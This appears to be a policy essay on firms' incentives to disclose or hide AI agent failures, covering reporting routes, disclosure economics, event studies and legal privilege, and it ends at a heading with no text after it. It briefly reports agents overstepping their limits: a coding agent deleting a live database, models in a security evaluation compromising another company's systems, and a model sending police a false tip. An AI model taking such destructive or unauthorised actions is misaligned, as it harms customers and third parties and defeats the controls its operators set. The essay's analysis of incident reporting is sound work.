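# Disclosure of AI agent failures: firms' incentives and mandatory incident reporting rules

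## Who knows about an agent's failure and who can report it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act with limited human direction, for example by running code, sending messages or filling in forms. Businesses use agents to write and maintain software, answer customers and move data between systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, many of them for finance and business operations.

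AI agents take actions, so their failures can do damage, such as deleting a file, paying the wrong account or breaking into someone else's computer system. The firm running the agent often learns of the failure first, and for a while its staff may be the only people who know. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules that require firms to report some AI failures to government. Both why firms withhold reports of agent failures and which failures the rules would reveal anyway depend on who can see a failure.

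### One deletion, seen from five places

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a company that sells appointment software to dental clinics asks a coding agent to clean up a test database on a Friday evening. The agent instead deletes the live database, which holds every clinic's bookings.

The model developer is the firm that trained the language model inside the agent. Its servers produced the delete command, so it may have a record within seconds, but that record is one among a vast number and may not show that the database was live. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. It also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers an arrangement under which they stored nothing by default. If the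 model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, the developer may never receive a record.

The product vendor built the coding agent around that model, writing the agent's standing instructions and the code that passes commands to outside tools. The vendor may hold the best log of the session, from the engineer's request to the agent's last action, but its staff do not know what the database was worth or whether a backup exists. Unless a customer complains or an automated check flags the session, nobody at the vendor has much reason to open the log.

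At the deploying company, the software stops working within minutes, and an engineer finds the command that caused the failure in the agent's session. The company knows which permissions it gave the agent, what the database held and how good the backups are. By Saturday morning a handful of employees could write a usable report, though they could not explain why the model produced the command.

The customer in this chain is a clinic that opens on Monday to find its calendar empty. Its staff can see the harm but not the cause. A notice about "a technical fault" would be accurate, but they wouldn't learn from it that an agent was involved. The outside third party is a patient who turns up for an appointment that no longer exists. The patient has no contract with any of the software firms and will probably blame the receptionist.

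Something close to this happened in April 2026, when an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a firm whose software serves car rental companies. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* lists the suppliers involved: Anthropic, which made the model; Cursor, the coding product built on it; and Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. The public found out because PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described the episode in a post on X, which drew more than 6.8 million views according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Because Crane blamed the suppliers, the case is weak evidence of what a deploying company does when it thinks the fault was its own.

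Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, trace much the same chain and conclude that nobody along it has complete information. They give three reasons why the company using an agent may not know the risks its suppliers built in. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks arise only when components from different firms are combined. The dental company's loss could be of that last kind, because a model that occasionally mistakes one database for another, an account with broad permissions and a backup stored beside the original might each have passed inspection separately.

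### Incidents, near misses and the names for the parties

An incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses matter because they tend to be far more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. It is unknown whether AI failures follow similar proportions, but if they do, a reporting system that collects only harmful events misses most of the warnings.

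The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, counts a failure as a near miss, or "near harm", only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). The event at the dental company could qualify if the engineer had cut off the agent's access a moment before the deletion. It usually would not if the agent's own built-in check had blocked the command, even though the agent would have attempted the same thing. The laws are narrower still. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU, California and New York laws define particular reportable events but leave the general word "incident" undefined.

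Three legal terms for the parties recur. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as the dental software company. A provider, in the EU AI Act, is whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The coding agent's vendor is therefore the agent's provider, and the firm that trained the model is the model's provider. US state laws use "frontier developer" for a company that trains models using more than a set amount of computing power. The model developer in the example may meet this definition, but the dental software company does not, regardless of how much damage its agent does. Other sources use these terms more loosely. Reed and colleagues, for example, call the agent's vendor the "deployer" and the company using the agent the "user".

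A laboratory that runs its own model internally, to write its code or to test the model's abilities, is both developer and deployer. It may hold nearly every log, and there is no customer to complain. Outsiders learn of a failure if the agent's actions reach another party's systems or if the firm tells them. Matias and Zhang recount that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI researchers ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards to stop their models from compromising another AI company's systems. Model developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had not been publicly known. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a firm failed to notice an incident or noticed it and did not disclose it.

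### Why an agent's failure is harder to trace than a chatbot's

A chatbot's error usually appears on the misled user's screen under the product's name, where the user can take a screenshot, but an agent's error is often a change in a system that nobody is watching. The deletion reached the dental company's database as an ordinary command from an authorized account, and the database's records might look the same if an engineer had made the mistake by hand.

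Security procedures do not help much here because they usually deal with intruders. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that when NIST, the US standards institute, asked for comments on agent security, Anthropic and Microsoft both replied that the federal government's standard definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

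Each tool that an agent uses adds another place to look. An agent that reads an email, checks a customer record, calls a payment service and updates a database may leave parts of its trail with four different firms. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator would need in order to put the trail back together:

- activity logs, covering the prompts, the outside material the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions;
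- documentation of the system and of recent changes to it;
- details of the tools, including what state each was in before and after the agent used it.

Even good logs are incomplete. For example, if the log of an agent that operates a web browser consists of browser snapshots, it may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The model's written reasoning can help, though it does not always match the process that produced the action.

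Automated monitoring catches only some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of faults in generative-AI cloud services, which found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. These were production services, whose staff and customers were in a position to notice when something went wrong. Agents can also harm people who are not knowingly using any AI product. For example, if an agent discards a job application, the applicant sees only that no reply came.

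### Where a report can go

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides reports into three kinds: mandatory reports, which regulations require organisations to make; voluntary reports, which individuals and groups may make, often under published guidelines; and citizen reports, which come from the public, journalists and watchdogs. For a firm deciding what to do, where a report goes matters at least as much as its kind, because the destination determines who will read it.

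A report to a regulator can stay out of public view. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?* that under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems (those used for listed purposes such as hiring or credit) must report serious incidents to national authorities but need not tell the public. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template covers the product's identity and software version, the dates when the incident began, ended and came to light, what went wrong and the likely cause. Providers can give the definitive cause later, in a final report. Reports can also go to a body that has no power to punish. For example, US aviation staff send voluntary safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

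Confidential reports are most useful when someone compares them, but the rules seldom require that. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI in eight of the twenty. Each duty that did exist required one party to report on what was within its own control, and none required anyone to combine reports across providers. If one model deleted databases at six companies through three vendors' products, each report could look like an isolated accident.

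Firms can also tell one another about failures. Several industries already run information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which members exchange warnings about security threats. In a submission to NIST, the Agentic Futures Initiative proposed using ISACs to share information about agents across sectors. A firm could then give others the technical detail they need to avoid the same failure, without announcing it publicly.

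A third route is to tell the people affected, with the vendor warning the dental software company and that company telling its clinics. Complaints go in the opposite direction, but they seldom get past the first company. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with product problems told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. The poll covered consumer products generally, but if clinics followed the same pattern, most of their complaints would stop at the dental software company, which already knows about the failure.

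Publishing an account, as Crane did, reaches everyone at once. Listed companies in the United States can also disclose failures publicly in their filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must include risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. This figure excludes blog posts and press statements. The study also covered only incidents that were already public, so it does not measure how many others the companies kept to themselves.

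### What the public databases collect

The remaining route is a public database, and the best-known ones rely almost entirely on published sources. Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database. An editor then checks that it describes a specific event, that the harm or near harm goes beyond ordinary friction, and that the event would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI system. Each new event gets its own record with a neutral description of about 500 characters, and editors add later articles about the event to that record. They record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. They also use "deployer" more broadly than the EU AI Act does. Allmendinger and colleagues mention a record that lists the hackers who exploited a Meta AI system as deployers, alongside Meta.

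The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also accepts submissions from the public, and under its definition an event is an incident only if it "becomes public". The AI Vulnerability Database is a third crowdsourced collection.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news, then summarise each incident or hazard from its top three articles. The OECD accepts that the monitor probably captures only a subset of what happens, and it is developing a way for people to submit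 cases directly. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the monitor with the other two large collections, 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents they counted between January 2016 and early September 2026 came from the OECD.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry built from news reports, names the model, the product and the company, gives the length of the outage and classes the event as harm to property and communities. It also lists the loss of reservations and customer records. 6abc reported that the data had since been restored, but the OECD monitor generates its summary when it adds an event and attaches new articles for only four days afterwards. The summary does not mention the agent's permissions or its logs. Ezell and colleagues found that neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD monitor contains the activity logs,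 system details or tool information that would explain why an agent failed.

If the dental software company restored its bookings over the weekend and told nobody, none of these databases would have a record of the failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that firms regularly discover subtle and unexpected failures internally when they deploy agents, and that no shared database collects them.

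## Weighing disclosure against silence

Suppose the dental software company has restored its bookings, only a few employees know that an agent caused the failure, and no law requires the company to tell anyone. Its managers can explain the failure to the clinics or say nothing and hope that nobody else tells them.

### What each choice costs the firm

Let L be what the company loses by disclosing the failure, through cancelled subscriptions, staff time and perhaps lawsuits. If it stays silent and someone else reveals the failure, it loses a larger amount, M, because customers object to the concealment as well as the deletion. If p is the chance that someone else reveals it, silence costs p × M on average, so it is cheaper than disclosure when p is less than L ÷ M.

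With L at $2 million and M at $6 million, silence is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below one in three. A $1 million fine, which the company pays only if it hides the failure and someone exposes it, raises M to $7 million and lowers the break-even chance to two in seven, or about 29%. If there is no fine but L falls to $1 million, the break-even chance is one in six, or about 17%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real firm.

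If the managers put the chance of exposure at 20%, the fine would not change their decision, because silence would cost $1.4 million on average and disclosure $2 million. Halving L would change it, because disclosure would then cost $1 million and silence $1.2 million on average. Halving L always moves the break-even point as far as doubling M does, so in this example the fine would have to be $6 million to move it that far. The firm discounts any fine by the chance of getting caught, but it pays L in full if it discloses.

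The model treats p as a single number, but the chance of exposure accumulates. If there is a 5% chance each month that an employee, a supplier or a customer reveals the failure, the cumulative chance passes one in three in the eighth month and reaches 46% after a year. A manager who thinks only about the next few weeks will underestimate the risk. The model also assumes that the firm cares only about average costs. A cautious firm might pay $2 million to avoid a small chance of losing $6 million, while a firm that would go bankrupt from either loss may as well stay silent and hope the failure isn't exposed.

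A more serious omission is the harm to everyone else. A patient's wasted trip to the dentist counts only if it eventually costs the company money, so the company may find silence cheaper even when disclosure would save other people far more than L. Managers also make these decisions, and their interests can differ from the company's. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers traded significantly in their own companies' shares while withholding news of cyberattacks. They were less likely to do so where state law clearly required them to report the attack.

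### Why buyers might assume the worst

According to a well-known economic argument, firms gain nothing from silence, because buyers will treat it as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and cannot lie, but may be vague. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

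The same logic would apply to ten vendors of coding agents whose products deleted between zero and nine customer databases last year, with one vendor at each number. If nobody publishes a figure, buyers assume the average of 4.5. The vendors with four or fewer deletions did better than that, so they publish. The silent vendors now average seven, so those with five and six publish too. The remaining three average eight, so the vendor with seven publishes, and then the one with eight. Only the vendor with nine is left, and buyers can infer its number from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

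*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, so his best strategy is to disclose everything. The result depends on communication costing nothing and on buyers being able to detect when the salesman is withholding something.

If buyers can't detect a failure, much of the pressure to disclose it disappears. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examines why managers withhold news that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a silent manager has any news. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a silent firm is hiding a failure, and that hidden failures cost $5 million on average. They will mark the firm down by $500,000.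 A manager whose failure would take $200,000 off the firm's value does better to disclose it, because silence costs more. A manager with a $3 million failure does better to keep quiet and take the same $500,000 markdown as silent firms with nothing to hide, so the serious failures stay secret.

Firms disclose more failures when investors are more suspicious of silence. If investors put the chance of concealment at 40% and the average hidden failure still cost $5 million, the markdown would be $2 million and firms would disclose any failure smaller than that. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) found the same pattern in a related model, where the threshold for disclosing information is lower when investors are more likely to know whether a firm has received it.

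The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that costly disclosure can also stop unravelling, even when everyone knows the manager is informed. A firm with fairly good news may decide that publishing it isn't worth the expense. Buyers then cannot assume that a silent firm has the worst record, because some silent firms have respectable records and firms with bad ones can hide among them.

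### Do agent failures meet the conditions?

The dental software company would find it relatively hard to claim ignorance. If clinics noticed the outage, they know that the company must have looked for a cause, and a vague answer about "a technical fault" may make them suspicious. But if the agent had copied patient records to the wrong folder without interrupting the service, the clinics would have no reason to ask. Even a well-resourced developer can be unaware of what its agents have done. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic did not detect it until late September, so its silence during those two months is not evidence about its willingness to disclose.

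Grossman and Milgrom also assume that sellers don't lie. This is more reasonable for apples, where the buyer can open the box and check, than for AI agent failures, where a clinic could not easily disprove a claim that an engineer, rather than the agent, deleted the database.

Grossman argues that when buyers cannot check quality, the seller can offer a warranty against something they can observe. A car buyer can't inspect how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down. The coding agent's vendor could similarly promise to pay for any live database that its product deletes. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality. The chance of losing a database also depends on the permissions the customer gave the agent and where the customer kept backups, so a good vendor might reasonably refuse to offer full cover.

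Disclosure also takes up engineers' time, because they have to reconstruct what the agent did, and a detailed account could show attackers how the company's systems work. A vendor with a good record might therefore decide not to disclose, which is the case Verrecchia describes.

Buyers may also be unable to compare vendors' failure counts, a problem the apple example avoids. A vendor with a million users will probably have more failures than one with a thousand, and a vendor that monitors its agents closely will find more of its failures. Buyers who prefer the shorter list would therefore reward small vendors and inattentive ones. The conditions for unravelling seem to hold best when customers can see the damage and already suspect an agent, and worst when a laboratory uses its own agents internally, since outsiders may not even know which tasks the agents perform.

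### What happened to share prices

The most direct evidence on whether hiding a failure costs more than admitting it comes from cyberattacks. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne summarise their study of 276 attacks on 156 US-listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack no later than outsiders discovered it. In 47, the company had known about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it when an outsider found out. In the other 86, the company called the attack immaterial or ignored the reports about it.

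The researchers then ran an event study, which measures how a company's shares moved relative to the market around the date investors learned the news.

| How investors learned of the attack | Cases | Change after three trading days | Change after about a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed it | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| The company withheld it and an outsider revealed it | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |

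The three-day fall for companies that disclosed was too small to distinguish from zero. The monthly figures would put the break-even chance of exposure at about one in five if used as L and M, but they are not a clean comparison because the withheld attacks were also worse. Those attacks scored higher on a severity index, and the companies' own damage estimates, where available, were about three times as large relative to firm value. Some of the extra fall therefore reflects the attack rather than the concealment. When the researchers controlled for damage, which they could do for only 38 attacks, withholding was associated with an additional three-day fall of about 2.3 percentage points. This evidence is statistically weak, but it suggests that investors punish concealment itself.

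The researchers found that companies withheld the more severe attacks, as Dye's model predicts. They also used the model to estimate how strongly investors must suspect an attack before managers disclose it. They assumed that losses from disclosed attacks were spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager would disclose, which made the largest loss twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing this by the 3.56% fall for withheld attacks gives about 40%, meaning that managers disclosed when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance of an attack. Without the assumption of an even spread, the researchers could say only that the figure was at least 20%.

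An average of 10 stock analysts followed companies that withheld attacks, compared with 14 for those that disclosed them, which fits the idea that firms keep quiet when fewer people are watching. Companies incorporated in states that required them to notify the attorney general of certain breaches withheld 12% of attacks, compared with 19% for companies incorporated elsewhere. The difference is modest and the sample is small, but it is some evidence that a legal duty changes behaviour.

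The study's main limitation is that it could include only attacks that eventually became public. When a company hides an attack successfully, its share price doesn't fall, so if most companies that hide attacks succeed, the average cost of hiding one is far lower than it appears in the table. It's also unclear how well the results apply to AI agents. A company can blame a criminal for a cyberattack, but a company whose own agent deleted customers' data chose to give that agent access.

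There is less research on AI failures themselves. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies, found that the failures reduced firm value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. The study compares failures by industry, firm size, timing and type, so it helps to estimate what a public failure costs a firm, but not how much a firm saves by disclosing the failure first.

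*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average short-term loss, 21%. But that average covers only five US firms, and one or two very bad cases could produce it. The loss across the rest of the financial industry was 0.13% over three days.

Such spillovers make event studies harder to interpret. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) discusses the possibility that bad news at one chipmaker raises a rival's share price. If a researcher measures the first company's loss against an index that includes the rival, the rival's gain lifts the index and makes the loss look larger than it was.

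Investors may also mark down firms' shares for AI failures that have not happened yet. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied US companies outside the technology sector when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over roughly two weeks, shares in companies with poor ratings for environmental, social and governance practices returned about 4 percentage points less than shares in those with good ratings, after allowing for how much each company stood to gain from AI. The ratings for data privacy and security mattered most. This looks a little like the markdown in Dye's model, in that investors discounted companies they thought more likely to have a serious failure. But the study covers a product launch, not an incident, and the ratings are only a rough measure of how well a company manages AI. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which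 draws on 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles, found that the effect on returns differed between categories of AI risk, so there is probably no single "AI risk discount".

None of this directly measures whether customers leave, which is likely to matter more to a small software company than how the stock market reacts. Alfi and Cone (2026) say in *Mapping the unknown* that nobody knows the total financial impact of AI incidents, because no one tracks them consistently. A manager trying to estimate L and M for an agent failure is therefore mostly guessing, and may well give more weight to L, which the company would pay now, than to M, which it might never pay.

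### The advantages of not finding out

So far we have assumed that the company knows about its failure, but it might prefer not to know. Suppose exposure would cost $6 million if the company had known, but only $4 million if it could truthfully say it hadn't. With a 25% chance of exposure, the failure costs an average of $1 million if the company never detects it and $1.5 million if it knows and stays silent. Disclosing it costs $2 million. On these numbers, the company is better off not looking for the failure, and it also saves the cost of looking.

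The advantage of ignorance is easily lost, because a company cannot fix a fault it has not found. If the fault had a one in five chance of causing a second loss of $6 million, ignorance would cost $2.2 million on average, making it the worst option. Customers may also reject ignorance as an excuse, since the company should have been monitoring an agent with access to their data. I expect the temptation to stay ignorant to be strongest when a failure harms outsiders but doesn't disrupt the company's own business, such as when an agent sends private records to the wrong address.

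A company can remain unaware of its agents' failures without anyone deciding to hide them. It might delete agent logs after a week, or let engineers and agents share an account so nobody can tell their commands apart. Both practices can have innocent explanations. Keeping fewer logs, for example, saves money and protects customers' privacy, so an outsider who finds logs missing cannot infer much about the company's motives.

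Internal definitions can have a similar effect. If the dental software company's policy defines an incident as the permanent loss of customer data, then a deletion followed by a successful restoration counts as a service interruption, and the people who decide about disclosure may never hear of it. Near misses are even easier to leave out. Similarly, CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that companies that don't disclose a cyberattack most often say it was immaterial, though the researchers suspect the real reason is usually fear of litigation.

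A wider definition can make reporting less useful. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that overly broad or ambiguous reporting requirements can discourage people from taking part, or make useful reports hard to find among poor ones. They are writing about government systems, but an engineer who must fill in a form whenever an agent misreads a file name will probably stop filling it in.

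Employees also have reasons not to report failures. An engineer who gave an agent access to a live database may lose a promotion or a job by reporting what went wrong, while most of the benefit goes to the company and its customers. If a backup restores everything, the engineer can easily call the problem a mistaken command and move on. Senior managers could then sincerely believe that their agents cause few problems, because the people who see the problems don't mention them. A candid report also records what engineers knew and when, which, as Hoefer notes, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety team.

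### Reasons to disclose

Some firms disclose anyway, partly out of conscience and partly to keep their customers' trust. A dental clinic that renews its subscription every year has to decide whether to believe the company's next assurance about its data. If the company promptly explains the deletion and says what it has changed, some clinics will leave, but those that stay will have some evidence that the company will tell them about the next failure. This benefit reduces L and could be large for a firm that depends on long relationships with customers. It is smaller for a firm whose customers buy once or have nowhere else to go.

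Speaking first also lets a firm influence how people understand the failure, as PocketOS's founder did by blaming the suppliers. A company that waits for someone else to report the failure may spend weeks correcting errors for people who now have reason to doubt it. But a company that speaks early may not yet know the cause, and a confident explanation that turns out to be wrong could damage trust more than a short delay.

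Disclosure can help other firms fix a shared flaw. If a model tends to confuse test and live databases, the first company to report it could save the next one from the same loss. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue that such information lets developers improve their safeguards and emergency plans, and that regular reporting makes admitting mistakes more normal. But the reporting company bears L while its competitors get much of the benefit, so a firm that considers only its own interests would rather read other firms' reports than write one.

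Kolt and colleagues propose reciprocity as a remedy, under which only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from others. In the cost model, access to other firms' reports offsets part of L. If that access were worth $500,000 to the dental software company, the net cost of disclosing would fall from $2 million to $1.5 million, and the break-even chance of exposure from one in three to one in four. Reciprocity works only if enough firms join to make the shared reports valuable, and if firms cannot qualify for access by reporting only trivial failures.

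Finally, a firm may disclose failures to influence regulation. Gailmard and colleagues note that regulators know much less than developers about the risks of AI products, partly because developers treat this information as a trade secret. A regulator that has read detailed reports of accidental deletions might require separate credentials for live databases, which most software companies could manage, whereas a less informed one might restrict coding agents altogether. But firms also have selfish reasons to disclose. Gailmard and colleagues note that companies sometimes lobby for regulation to protect themselves from potential competitors, and a large developer could use its reports to argue for safeguards that smaller rivals can't afford. Regulators would still learn something from those reports if they took into account that the developer chose which failures to include.

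## How liability, contracts and insurance discourage reports

Lawsuits can make up a large part of L, the loss a firm expects from disclosing a failure, and a candid report makes some of them easier for plaintiffs to win. Suppose an engineer at the dental software company writes a two-page account on the Monday after the deletion. The engineer explains that the agent was using an administrator's account with access to both the test and live databases. A colleague had warned about this in March, but the team put off the fix until after a product launch. The backup survived only because the agent did not try to delete it. This account would help other engineers prevent a similar failure, but a clinic's lawyer could also use it to sue the company.

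### How a report becomes evidence

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A clinic that sued over its lost bookings would ask for everything the company had written about the cause. To prove negligence, the clinic would have to show that the company owed it reasonable care, failed to take that care and so caused its loss. The engineer's account identifies the failure and, more damagingly, shows that staff had known about the risk for months. Without the March warning, the company could argue that nobody had foreseen the failure.

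Investigators' recommendations can also hurt the company. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes a lawyer's worry that if investigators list nine fixes, the client makes only three, and one of the other six would have prevented the next incident, the list becomes evidence of carelessness. US federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove negligence, but many admit the investigation that led to it. Fixing an account's permissions is therefore legally safer for the company than explaining in writing why they needed fixing.

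A claimant in a product liability case has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the firm was careless. The European Union's revised product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, counts software as a product. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules.

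Many EU countries have no equivalent of US discovery, so the directive's rules on evidence could matter a great deal there. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

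This penalises a firm for withholding a report but not for failing to write one, because the duty covers only evidence the firm has. Avoiding written reports doesn't fully protect the firm, because courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A case in which nobody could reconstruct why an agent harmed someone might well meet that test.

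Two other provisions create opposing incentives. When judging whether a product was defective, courts must consider any recall or other safety measure the firm took, so withdrawing an agent feature after a failure could count against its maker. But an injured person has only three years to sue once they know, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. A public report could start the three-year period, whereas silence could leave the firm open to a lawsuit until the claim expires, normally after ten years.

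The directive would not help the clinics, because it compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that has at least some private use, and the destruction or corruption of purely private data. A patient whose infection worsened after a missed appointment might have a claim, as might a family whose photographs a personal agent erased. The firm cannot limit its liability to them by contract.

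Consumer-protection and securities claims depend on what a firm told people. Suppose the coding agent's vendor advertises that its product cannot touch live data, months after an internal report recorded that it had. A consumer regulator or a misled buyer could use the report to show that the vendor knew the advertisement was false. In a securities case, shareholders argue that a listed company misled them, and the date on an incident report can show what executives could have known when they reassured investors. Disclosing the incident is also risky, because shareholders may sue over the fall in share price that follows.

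In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the lawyer Alana McMullin lists both types of claim among the main kinds of AI litigation so far, alongside intellectual property, privacy and discrimination. The article also cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found AI-related lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure includes many patent and copyright cases, so it is a poor measure of how often agent failures lead to lawsuits.

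### What legal privilege protects

Legal privilege lets a firm keep some documents out of discovery. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, and it can extend to an outside expert the lawyer hires to help give that advice. Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. The log of the agent's session is an ordinary business record, and the engineer's two-page document probably is too, since no lawyer asked for it.

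Firms therefore often have a lawyer hire the investigators, but courts do not always accept that this keeps the investigators' report privileged. Lowenstein Sandler's *Recent Decision Highlights Considerations for Asserting Privilege* (2021) describes a ruling against a law firm that had suffered a cyberattack. The firm had used the report for several purposes besides litigation, and the court held that having outside counsel hire the investigators was not enough to protect the report from disclosure. The court also found that the firm had wanted the investigators for their cybersecurity expertise, not to help a lawyer give legal advice.

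Records of routine safety work have even less protection. After the health insurer Premera Blue Cross suffered a breach in 2015, it tried to withhold technology audits from the previous two years. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, the court did not allow this because the audits were a normal part of running the business. By the same reasoning, a company's regular tests of its agents and its log of near misses would rarely be protected, because people seldom expect a lawsuit over something that did no harm. Some of the records most useful for preventing accidents are therefore among the easiest for a plaintiff to obtain.

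A firm can also lose attorney-client privilege over a document by showing it to any outsider, though work-product protection usually survives unless the outsider is an adversary. US courts disagree about whether a firm that gives privileged material to a regulator can still withhold it from private plaintiffs. Congress has removed this risk for some cybersecurity reports, but a company that sent its lawyers' analysis to a public incident database would be very unlikely to keep it out of court.

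### How lawyers limit written reports

Schwarcz and colleagues studied how these rules affect the response to cyberattacks. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 video interviews with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how attacks happened. They took notes instead of recording because early discussions suggested that recording would make people uncomfortable, and they later sent participants a summary of the findings to check.

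About half of the 23 lawyers told investigators as standard practice not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Many of the lawyers blamed court rulings that denied protection to investigators' reports on breaches at the bank Capital One and the convenience-store chain Rutter's. One said that about three-quarters of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at most a quarter do now.

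Lawyers also shaped the reports that investigators did write. One lawyer told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days about whether a report could call a server vulnerable. Several lawyers especially wanted to keep recommendations out.

Lawyers were more willing to commission a written report when an attack had succeeded despite good security, and less willing when the client had been negligent or was likely to face a lawsuit. A company's own records may therefore be biased before anyone considers telling a regulator, because they include its most excusable failures and omit the ones it most needs to study.

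Most of the investigators thought that these habits did lasting damage. Technical staff had to leave calls once they had given the lawyers the facts they needed, and later had no document they could use to persuade management to pay for improvements. Many lawyers replied that they could pass on recommendations orally, but others doubted that this was enough, and one investigator said that a list of 7,000 network addresses could not be read out over the phone.

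The interviews cannot establish how common each practice is. The researchers recruited mainly specialists in responding to cyberattacks, and lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were the most likely to avoid reports. In-house lawyers, whom the researchers did not interview, might behave differently.

It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to AI agents, but the same habits could do more harm with agents. An oral briefing can convey that an attacker used a stolen password, but an investigator may need the whole sequence of prompts, tool results and permissions to explain why an agent chose the wrong database. If nobody records this sequence before the model developer deletes its copy of the session, which may happen within 30 days, the explanation could be lost permanently.

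### What the contracts allow firms to say

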